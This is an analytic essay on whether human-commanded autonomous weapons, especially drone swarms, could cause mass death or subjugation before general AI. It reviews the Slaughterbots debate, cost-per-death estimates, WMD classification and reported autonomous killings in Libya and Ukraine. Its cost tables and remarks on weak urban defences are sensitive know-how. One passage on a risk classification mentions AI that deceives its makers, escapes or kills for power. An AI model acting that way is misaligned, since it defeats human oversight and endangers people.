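# Catastrophic Risks from Autonomous Robots and Weapons under Human Command before General AI

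## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by anyone. Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. Navies have for years used guns that shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor aiming them, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. Cheap drones and image-recognition software now let armies use autonomous weapons against trucks and people too.

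The claim is that armed machines with no goals beyond their assigned tasks could let a small group of people cause a catastrophe, or subjugate a population, before anyone builds AI with general human abilities. Most discussion of AI and catastrophe instead concerns machines that are smarter than people and pursue their own goals.

That is two claims. In the first, attackers kill a very large number of people over minutes, months or a few years. In the second, rulers use armed machines to control a population that cannot remove them, and they may do it with few deaths, because people who expect to be shot stay at home. Evidence for one outcome is weak evidence for the other, because a regime needs weapons that work every day for decades and people to repair them, while the weapons used in a massacre only have to work once.

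### One gun, several settings

South Korea's military briefly deployed a sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-A1, in the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke note in a book chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe that the gun had an optional autonomous mode. A hypothetical, simplified version of that gun guarding a strip of empty ground makes the terms easier to tell apart.

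On the gun's first setting, the camera detects a human shape, an alarm sounds in a guard post, and a soldier looks at a screen. The gun fires only if the soldier presses a button. This setting is an example of human control, which means that a person chooses or approves each target and can stop the attack.

An officer can also switch the gun to autonomous mode at dusk and go to bed. The gun then fires at anything person-shaped that enters the strip. It is now an autonomous weapon, although its hardware and software haven't changed. A weapon is under human command if people decide whether, where and for how long it operates, even if the machine picks the individual targets. This gun is still under human command because the officer chose the strip and the night.

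In an intermediate setting, the gun fires without waiting for permission, but a soldier watching the screen can cancel a shot. The Pentagon calls such a gun an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It belongs with autonomous weapons under human command because nobody approves the target. The veto's effectiveness depends on how many seconds the soldier has to use it and whether the soldier is alert.

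On every setting, the software inside the gun is a narrow system, meaning a program that does a limited task and forms no plans or aims of its own. Its task is to find and track human shapes, and the gun would go on firing even if the war ended overnight. General AI would match or exceed people at nearly all kinds of thinking and could pursue broad goals. If told to keep the border quiet, it might move the guns, draft a ceasefire offer, or conclude that the garrison was causing the unrest.

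Governments and humanitarian bodies draw these lines in roughly the same places, though some important boundaries are unclear. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as a shape, a heat signature or a weight, trigger its attack. The definition does not require AI, so it covers landmines, but it excludes drones that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

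The Pentagon's definition is close to this. Its policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Pentagon also has a semi-autonomous category, for weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which that phrase is hard to apply. A brigade launches a drone swarm (many drones that share information and coordinate their actions) at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for each tank, the policy does not make clear whether a person selected those targets.

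The same article describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on its setting rather than its hardware, and an outsider examining the wreckage often cannot tell which setting the operators used.

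### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In their *Introduction* to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) gave an early and deliberately loose definition of a global catastrophe. An event that killed 10,000 people might not qualify, while one that killed 10 million, or cost 10 trillion dollars, would. Ten million deaths is a clear case, not a minimum, so the definition leaves open the thousandfold range between the two death tolls.

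The vague definition of "catastrophic" rarely matters for pandemics or asteroids, where the feared death tolls exceed any threshold, but plausible estimates for weapons meet some thresholds and not others. Maas and colleagues therefore set a threshold of at least one million deaths, across at least several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They concede that any threshold is contestable.

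This definition has some odd consequences. According to the same chapter, the atomic bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and at least 74,000 in Nagasaki. Together, that is about a fifth of the threshold. A government that used armed machines to kill two million of its own citizens inside one country would also fall outside the definition, because of where the deaths occurred. The chapter lists mass internal repression and genocide among the edge cases that need more research, which seems right, since its definition handles those cases worst.

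The choice of death threshold can change the conclusion even when the evidence stays the same. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They also accept that such swarms, if development continues, could in principle inflict mass casualties on cities. An attack could kill many times more people than the deadliest terrorist attack in history and still not count as a global catastrophe. A reader who set the threshold at 100,000 deaths could therefore find the same chapter alarming.

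Other papers use even higher thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophe. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation. A million deaths is a reasonable working threshold for mass killing because it excludes most wartime atrocities but is low enough that conventional weapons might conceivably reach it.

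These death counts don't measure subjugation, so they would leave out a dictatorship that rules by threat. Chin's second clause could cover subjugation if the damage to political order were wide enough, and the 2008 book includes totalitarianism among its risks. Assessing subjugation requires knowing how many people live under the regime, how long it lasts, and whether they still have any way to end it.

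### What "before general AI" means in late 2026

The phrase "before general AI" is hard to interpret because people disagree about whether general AI has arrived. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been achieved, while recent research papers said that it had not (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). A month earlier, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, concluded that by reasonable standards generally intelligent systems already exist, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

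Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that this confuses success at particular tasks with intelligence as a whole. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, also answered no, because the models of early 2026 beat humans at some cognitive tasks but lost to almost everyone at others. As of late 2026, the strongest models do research-level mathematics and work as agents on long tasks with little supervision, so the case for "not yet" is weaker than it was in the spring.

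The armed machines in question run on much narrower software than the models that prove theorems. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and its onboard software can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. That is a serious ability in a weapon, but it requires only a small program that recognizes targets and steers the drone.

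So it makes more sense to define "before general AI" by the AI used in an operation than by the date. A case counts if people set every aim and the harm does not depend on general AI anywhere in the operation. Cases are harder to classify when the weapon uses only narrow AI but a far more capable model helps the headquarters. Just Security points to the war in Iran, where AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon is fired. If a commander with a frontier model needs ten staff officers and one without it needs a hundred, the reduction in staff comes from the planning software, not the drones.

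Timing also matters because building enough drones takes years, and general AI could arrive first. It may then give attackers more destructive weapons or give defenders better protection. In work that Maas and colleagues summarise, Alexey Turchin argued that drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only under quite specific conditions, one of which is that more advanced technologies such as general AI are delayed.

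Turchin and David Denkenberger had earlier classified AI dangers in general, including such weapons, in a grid. The rows are three broad levels of AI power: narrow AI; "young" AI, which is somewhat above human level but not yet overwhelmingly so; and mature AI, which has taken over the world. The columns sort disasters by whose agency causes them, including human error, human terror, humans who knowingly run a risk for gain, AI with the wrong goals, AI that serves malevolent people, and the interaction of many parties.

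At the narrow level, the grid lists swarms of small killer drones under human terror and "wrong command to robotic army" under human error. The cells for AI with bad goals of its own are empty. One level up, the columns for purely human agency are empty, and the entries concern AI that deceives its makers, escapes or kills for power. The grid shows where to aim prevention, which for narrow weapons means at programmers, operators, armies and terrorists. Turchin and Denkenberger add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help with these weapons, because narrow systems depend on people.

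The grid assumes that its levels arrive roughly in sequence, with even odds of human-level AI by 2061, a date taken from a 2017 survey of researchers. But in late 2026, very capable models and very simple armed drones exist at the same time. The paper judges killer drones unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but its threshold for one is the highest of any discussed above. It considers such drones more likely to add to global instability, and it raises the possibility that governments would use them to suppress dissent, perhaps to the point of global totalitarianism.

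### Is autonomy the danger, or the people using it?

Some people hold that autonomy itself creates a new danger, partly because users know less about each attack. The ICRC stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and likely will not know, which person or object will trigger an attack, or exactly where and when. A soldier who shoots a farmer by remote control has misjudged that farmer, but an officer who deployed an autonomous weapon and was asleep when it fired made no judgement about him. Swarms make this worse because interactions between drones can produce behaviour that no commander could reasonably have foreseen.

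The other part of the claim is about how many people can be killed. When every shot needs a person, killing is limited by the number of people willing to do it, and soldiers tire, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse. If machines replace them, the limit becomes how many machines someone can buy, which is the fear behind the 2017 film "Slaughterbots". Critics of these weapons add that leaders may go to war more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk.

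The opposing view is that the danger lies in what people choose to do with weapons, since mass killing is far older than software. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty against many of these weapons, insists that a human always decides to launch one. On this view, the setting on the sentry gun is an order like any other, and the remedies are the familiar ones: law, discipline and politics. Several of the attacks people fear may not need autonomy either, a point Maas and colleagues make about strikes on power plants and other critical infrastructure. Velez-Green, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the Korean sentry gun itself to argue that such weapons make war less likely in some circumstances.

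Classifying the danger by cause does not settle the matter, partly because researchers classify it differently. Turchin and Denkenberger put killer drones under human terror. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has a category for malicious use but discusses autonomous weapons under a different one, the competitive pressure that pushes militaries to deploy AI before it is safe.

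Landmines are evidence for both sides. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and calls the humanitarian consequences of their use unacceptable, which supports the worry about weapons whose users do not know whom they will hit. But landmines cause this harm without any machine intelligence, and governments could respond with rules about which mines people may lay.

The two camps can agree on every fact about the sentry gun and still disagree about what would have happened if it had only its first setting. If the officer could easily have found soldiers to press the button all night, the autonomous mode only saved wages. If the soldiers would have refused, or there were too few of them, the autonomous mode made the killing possible.

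### Three questions for any case

The first step in testing the claim against actual events and published estimates is to ask how much harm is possible. Deaths are compared with the one-million threshold, though tolls well short of it still need counting. If the feared outcome is subjugation, the harm depends on how far the rule would extend and how permanent it would be.

Another question is how few people the operation needs. The count should include everyone whose cooperation is required, such as technicians, suppliers and drivers, as well as whoever gives the order. For example, a weapon that needs one operator and four hundred mechanics requires at least 401 people.

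The two camps disagree about how much autonomy adds to what the same people could already do with piloted drones, artillery or rifles. This question is also the easiest to skip, because when a result is horrifying, the technology tends to look responsible.

A thousand of the hypothetical sentry guns along a border could cause large-scale harm only if a great many people had to cross it. Few guards would be needed, though people would still have to bring ammunition. What autonomy adds depends on the guards the guns replaced and whether those guards would have fired.

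## How many drones would it take to kill a million people?

Nearly all published estimates of mass killing by autonomous weapons concern small armed drones, because a drone can fly to its victims, while a sentry gun can kill only people who walk in front of it. The best-known estimate implies that an attacker could kill a million people with two million drones, for about $400 million. There is little evidence for its assumption that half the drones would each kill someone. If only one in a hundred did, the attacker would need a hundred million drones, which would cost about $100 billion at a more realistic price of about $1,000 each.

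### The film and the argument it started

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, released the short film "Slaughterbots" in November 2017. In it, an executive of a fictional company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and says that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers later use such drones against politicians and student activists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ends the film with an appeal for a ban.

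The executive does not give the city's size. If half the city is 500,000 people, the price is $50 per death, an eighth of what the institute's Anthony Aguirre later estimated.

The argument behind the film is older. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) said the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons came from their scalability, the ability to add weapons without adding crews, more than from any superiority over human soldiers. Size and price matter too. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that robot tanks were not the main worry, because a new American tank cost around $9 million and there were far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

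Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomy in weapons, answered the film a month later in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) called it effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". Scharre's list of the film's assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, has four items:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
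- No effective defences against them exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The film's plot needs all four, so the doubts about each one add up. But a government that used such drones against a neighbour or its own citizens would need only mass production and weak defences. The list is therefore a stronger objection to the film than to the fear that states could use drones as weapons.

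Scharre also conceded that nothing can keep the basic technology away from terrorists, because anyone can buy a hobby drone and the software is already widely available. The disagreement was about how large an attack terrorists could mount.

Russell and Aguirre, with Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in January 2018 in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, which Bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) excerpts at length. They argued that a few people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of weapons, as an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". In response to doubts about mass production, they noted that manufacturers were already producing small anti-personnel drones in quantity. They also estimated that the Islamic State's 2015 budget, about $2 billion, could probably have bought millions of autonomous weapons if these were available on the black market.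 This estimate assumes that terrorists could get military weapons, which was one of the points in dispute.

On defences, Russell and colleagues cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in the Second World War. The British had every reason to find countermeasures, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties these were at most 1.5 percent effective, a lower rate than nine months earlier. The example is awkward for their argument, though, because it shows that a weapon can get past defences and still kill very few people. The Blitz killed a little over 40,000 civilians, about one per sortie. Many people were in shelters, and many bombs hit nobody.

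*Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) was the final reply in the exchange. Armed groups had just used small numbers of unmanned craft to attack a Russian air base in Syria and an oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre expected larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved the term "weapons of mass destruction". At the start of the article, which CNAS (2018) carries, Scharre observed that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but differed over politics and how institutions respond to a new weapon.

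Russell later told Breaking Defense that the remaining obstacle was producing the weapons in large numbers, and he thought a treaty could prevent that. Scharre told the publication that he expected spending on countermeasures to rise if the threat grew.

Russell's point about mass production also complicates the claim about small groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) argues that autonomy lets a single individual cause mass destruction. One person might be enough to launch a million drones, but producing and storing them takes factories, suppliers and warehouses, and so a great many people. Those people don't have to agree to a massacre, because they could build the drones for an ordinary war and a commander could misuse the stockpile later. So the people to worry about are those who control a large existing stockpile, and there may not be many of them.

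### Ten billion drones

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin asked whether drones could kill everyone on Earth. The paper starts with a deliberately crude model that rounds the world's population up to ten billion, allots one drone to each person, and assumes that every drone finds its victim and works perfectly. At $30 each, the price of the cheapest small camera drone on a wholesale website at the time, the drones would cost $300 billion.

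Turchin thought neither terrorists nor superpowers could afford that sum, even before counting delivery and defences, and concluded that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would cost $30 million. This estimate is so low that it plainly omits most of the difficulty of killing that many people.

Turchin assumed a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, which allows $10 a drone. Future mass production might bring the price that low. The paper applies a standard industrial rule under which a thousandfold increase in output cuts unit cost sevenfold, or about 18 percent for each doubling. Starting from a bulk price a little under $10, this gives a unit cost of about $1.30.

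The demand forecast behind this proved far too high. Turchin cited a projection that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. Maas and colleagues estimate that around five million were sold in 2020.

Turchin turned the common objections into conditions that would all have to hold before swarms became a global catastrophic risk:

- General AI arrives years later than good narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
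- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- Defences lag behind attack.
- Great powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for use against civilians.

The paper adds that drones would need a range of over a thousand kilometres, when the small ones of 2018 managed one or two.

Turchin described a scenario in which drones cause human extinction because general AI is delayed, states build huge stockpiles of drones, and someone accidentally orders an attack on all humans. The paper gives this a probability of roughly 1 percent but does not derive the number or specify a time period, so it is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible". Because the scenario depends on an accident, the estimate is also of little use for judging the risk of deliberate killing by a small group. Turchin thought drones were much more likely to add to the destruction of a world war alongside nuclear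 and biological weapons.

### Aguirre's sum

Aguirre priced a smaller massacre in the Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The essay defines a weapon of mass destruction as one through which a single person can directly kill many people with very little supporting organisation. As a formula, Aguirre's estimate is:

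cost = deaths × unit price ÷ success rate × delivery factor

Aguirre assumed that mass production could lower the price of a drone to $100, that half the drones would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost. Each death would then cost $100 ÷ 0.5 × 2, or $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill 200,000 people, and puts the cost of each nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development.

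The table repeats the calculation for a million deaths, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery and assumes one death per successful drone.

| Unit price | Drones that kill | Drones needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 2 | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 1 in 2 | 2 million | $2 billion |
| $500 | 1 in 4 | 4 million | $4 billion |
| $500 | 1 in 100 | 100 million | $100 billion |

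The $500 price comes from Choussat (2026), an essay by Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety, and is for the cheap explosive drones that dominate current wars. The essay also reports that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets, which suggests one death for every four drones as a starting point. That rate is high, because a drone can reach its target without killing anyone. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented to show what would happen if defences and shelter worked well.

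Raising the price per drone from $100 to $500 multiplies the total cost by five, while lowering the success rate from one in two to one in a hundred multiplies it by fifty. The success rate is also the least known number, since nobody has carried out such an attack. The cheapest attack in the table would cost a fifth of the Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget, and the most expensive would cost the most that Turchin thought a superpower would pay.

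A single success rate also doesn't account for changes during an attack. The first drones would find people in the open who did not know what was happening, while later ones would find empty streets and alert defenders. The average success rate over a million deaths would therefore probably be much lower than the rate in the first few minutes, and multiplying up from 100,000 deaths leaves out this decline.

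The assumption of one death per drone could be too high or too low, since several drones might pursue the same person or one might kill several people. The delivery factor has even less support, because Aguirre's essay gives no calculation for it. A doubling is plausible for one city but may be far too low for attacks across several regions of the world.

A critical reply to the essay, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, made two further objections. Small drones have short ranges, so an attack launched from a few places could threaten only a limited area. And three years after the film, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were harder to build or less useful than the institute claimed. The objection about range still holds, but the second has weakened as armies have moved towards more autonomy.

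### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in unmanned weapons, argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, that "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms" are weapons of mass destruction. The drones in such a swarm carry weapons, move by themselves and choose their own targets.

The study distinguishes a swarm, whose drones coordinate among themselves, from "drones en masse". These may be just as numerous, but people coordinate them, either live or by programming their movements in advance. Swarms are harder to build, especially for armed groups, and have an extra weakness because a defender can attack the communication between the drones.

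The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no agreed definition, and an earlier review found twenty in use within the US government alone. Kallenborn therefore asked why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a special class, and tested swarms against three reasons: how much harm the weapons do, whether they are morally different, and whether they kill in an unusual way.

Kallenborn argues in the study that a large enough swarm could exceed any casualty threshold, but accepts that swarms are less lethal than the traditional weapons. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn points to Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because light-show drones usually follow programmed routes, which would make them drones en masse rather than a swarm by Kallenborn's own definition, and they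 fly where nobody is trying to stop them.

The moral test depends on whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. It would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, even in rain or shadow, and then work out whether the person with the rifle is a soldier or a farmer. Kallenborn judged that machines would not be able to do this in the near term. The risk to civilians grows if the weapon can move. A stationary gun turret that picks its own targets on Antarctic sea ice endangers almost nobody, but one on wheels could drive into a research station.

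Drone swarms fail the remaining test because they kill with ordinary weapons. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons use radiation, disease or poison and require special protection.

Classifying these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under the treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of orbit, and might make governments more willing to intervene against a regime that used them. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, and 63 percent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

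But a swarm could qualify for the label without being able to cause a global catastrophe. The casualty thresholds Kallenborn mentions are in the low thousands, hundreds of times below one million deaths. The 2020 study also found no true swarm attack from which to judge the harm.

### Production, delivery and cheaper alternatives

Maas and colleagues took Aguirre's calculation seriously but thought drone swarms alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They doubted that terrorists could expand an attack to a global scale, or prepare one that large without anyone noticing.

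States could do more, but many have other ways to kill on this scale. The chapter cites estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead, so Aguirre's $40 million for 100,000 deaths is about the price of one. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft. On cost alone, swarms look somewhat worse than most existing weapons of mass destruction. But swarms need no nuclear material, which other states guard closely, so they are more tempting to a government without nuclear weapons than to one that has them.

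The production argument relied on figures from before the war in Ukraine. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's estimated that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, which made an attack with millions of drones look implausible. The chapter also cited the five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million a year by 2030. It accepted that a catastrophe could become possible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to making weapons.

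The war in Ukraine has far exceeded the Jane's forecast for attack drones. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* puts the number of drones that Ukraine and Russia have deployed in the millions. Even if only a couple of million carry explosives, that is about a thousand times the forecast. Jane's was probably counting larger and more expensive machines, but the gap still shows how far the market has moved toward smaller, cheaper ones. DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) judged that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper.

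A large state at war could therefore plausibly produce the four million drones in the table. Yet the millions of drones used in Ukraine have not killed a million people. Most had human pilots, many were aimed at vehicles or equipment, and the soldiers they targeted were expecting them. So the war leaves much less doubt that a state could build that many drones, but it gives some reason to doubt their success rates.

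The chapter's point about delivery has held up better. Maas and colleagues observe that their production figures do not address how an attacker would get the drones to their targets. Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes. Making the drones smaller does not solve the problem, because tiny machines have little power or range and may be good for little more than reconnaissance. The chapter's definition of a global catastrophe also requires deaths in several regions, so an attacker would have to deliver drones to each of them.

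Maas and colleagues also gave reasons why they might be wrong. Fear of a war between major powers could push states to build far more drones, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing "super swarms" of up to a million. Unit costs could fall. A drone might also kill more than one person, but the supply of the weapons it carried would then be the limit.

### Civilians, soldiers and the state of defences

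Choussat argues that a massacre is easier to automate than a battle, so autonomous drones could become capable of one before they work well in combat. On this view, armies' continued reliance on human pilots is less reassuring than some people think.

A drone in battle has to avoid attacking its own side, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. People are still better at this than software. An attacker willing to kill anyone needs almost none of these abilities, because the software only has to recognise a human being. Choussat quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that someone who doesn't care about civilians can "hit any target that moves".

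This changes what Kallenborn's moral test implies. If a swarm cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, a law-abiding army has good reason not to use it, but someone planning a massacre does not. Progress in military autonomy is therefore a poor guide to when the danger will arrive.

The argument seems right about target selection, but the success rate also depends on whether a drone arrives, finds people and gets past whatever protects them. Choussat expects a system capable of this to cost thousands of dollars at first, if it does not already. As an illustration, if each drone cost $3,000 and one in four succeeded, killing a million people would cost $24 billion.

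Defences are improving, and governments are spending heavily on them. Future Timeline (2025) describes a race to build comprehensive protection against drones and shows a British weapon that brought down a swarm with radio waves. The war in Ukraine offers better evidence than any demonstration, because three-quarters of some types of drone fail to arrive there, and jamming, guns, nets and interceptors clearly account for some of those losses.

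Choussat accepts that defences can work well in one place but doubts that they can cover a city. They have to be in place before an attack, they are expensive, and interceptors can cost far more than the drones they destroy. Jamming, the most important defence in Ukraine so far, works largely by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, so it is less effective against a drone that flies without a pilot. Turchin had argued earlier that defences generally appear in response to new weapons, so they tend to arrive late and cost more.

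In his original article, as quoted by Mind Matters, Scharre argued the opposite, that every military technology has a countermeasure and that even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Both views can be true in different places. An air base that expects an attack can buy layers of protection, while a city at peace is protected mostly by the walls and doors of its buildings. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many drones those would stop, and the number could change the cost of killing a million people by tens of billions of dollars.

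Because of the same uncertainty, experts disagree about whether any state would want such a weapon. Kallenborn thought that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because an enemy has many possible defences and nuclear weapons are more reliable. Choussat thinks they could appeal to weaker states, because they would frighten a whole city and, unlike a disease, would stay where the attacker sent them. Choussat agrees that most governments have had little reason to build them, because armies want weapons that discriminate and the great powers already have nuclear arsenals. The essay is vague on timing, and treats 5, 10 and 15 years as equally worth preparing for.

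Autonomy matters much more when the killing has to happen quickly. If each human pilot could fly ten drones a day, using the four million drones in the table in a single day would take 400,000 pilots. No small group could recruit that many, so it would need autonomous drones. Spread over a year, the same number of flights would take about 1,100 pilots. A foreign attacker would rarely get a year, because the victims' government would fight back, but a regime killing its own people might.

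## Reported killings by drones that chose their own targets

An attack that fast would need drones that find and kill people with nobody watching. Journalists have reported what they called the first such killing at least three times: after fighting in Libya in 2020, after a Ukrainian test in about 2024, and after a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence is strongest for the Zaporizhzhia attack. Together, the three reports cover about five deaths.

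### Libya, 2020

In the spring of 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government drove the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli with a great deal of Turkish help. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo (2021) described the campaign in a 548-page report, but mentioned autonomous weapons in only a few sentences. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". In the same sentence, it also listed other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they have a target to strike. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

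The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone from the Turkish company STM. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using its camera.

Because the panel's first sentence uses the word "or", it would be true even if ordinary armed drones, flown by pilots, had made every attack. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, and a drone that can work without a radio link may still have one. As WRVO (2021) pointed out at the time, the panel does not say explicitly that the autonomous weapons killed anyone.

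Zachary Kallenborn, who had argued that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, wrote that the report strongly implied deaths, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Part of the case was the phrase "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean casualties among Haftar's forces in general. In the panel's text, the phrase refers to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which are truck-mounted missile launchers. They have crews, so people may well have died in them. But the panel attributes those losses to piloted drones and autonomous weapons in combination, so the phrase doesn't establish whether an autonomous weapon killed anyone.

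The evidence behind the passage is thin. A footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The passage cites no software, flight records or video that could show who or what picked the targets, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic. Artillery and rockets were also hitting the troops. In The Verge's article, Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but added that "we don't necessarily know if it was". Rešlová reprints the article as a teaching case in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

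Turkey denied the UN report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of the country's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. STM, the drone's maker, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the company's own brochure, which had advertised machine-learning software for use against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." Neither the brochure nor the denial is strong evidence, since STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities before the report and to play them down afterwards.

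*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), offers the most careful guess about what the drones did. It says they could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not weigh one objective against another or change tactics. If so, people decided to pursue a defeated force and programmed the mission, and software may have decided which truck or man to hit. The institute says it is "impossible to say" whether the software did. Even a captured drone might not have settled the question, because a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode looks exactly like one flown by a person.

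### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The next claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who said that his company's drones had killed people after choosing their own targets. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026, after he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

About two years earlier, Kokhanovskyy said, the Ukrainian military had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew a programmed distance for about ten minutes, then switched to what the company called "Terminator mode", in which software searched the area for targets. Nobody could watch or intervene, because the drones sent back no video and had no other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’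 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flew over afterwards to check the results, which were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, it is a very clear example of an autonomous weapon under human command, because people chose the stretch of front, the moment and the number of drones, and software chose everything else. The published details describe each of the ten drones searching for targets but don't describe the drones coordinating with one another, although Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a small swarm.

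The only public evidence is Kokhanovskyy's account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to. The drones transmitted nothing, so there is no recording of the attacks. Pictures taken later could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but they could not establish that an autonomous drone was responsible. This was some of the most heavily contested ground in the war, and a truck hit by an autonomous drone looks much like one hit by a piloted drone.

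As a manufacturer, Kokhanovskyy has an obvious reason to boast. But his claim describes something that Ukraine's rules reportedly forbid, so inventing it would be riskier than inventing a claim about range or accuracy. He also wants those rules changed, and is now building a 64-drone battery that will intercept other aircraft and need a person only at the last step, according to another article in Small Wars Journal.

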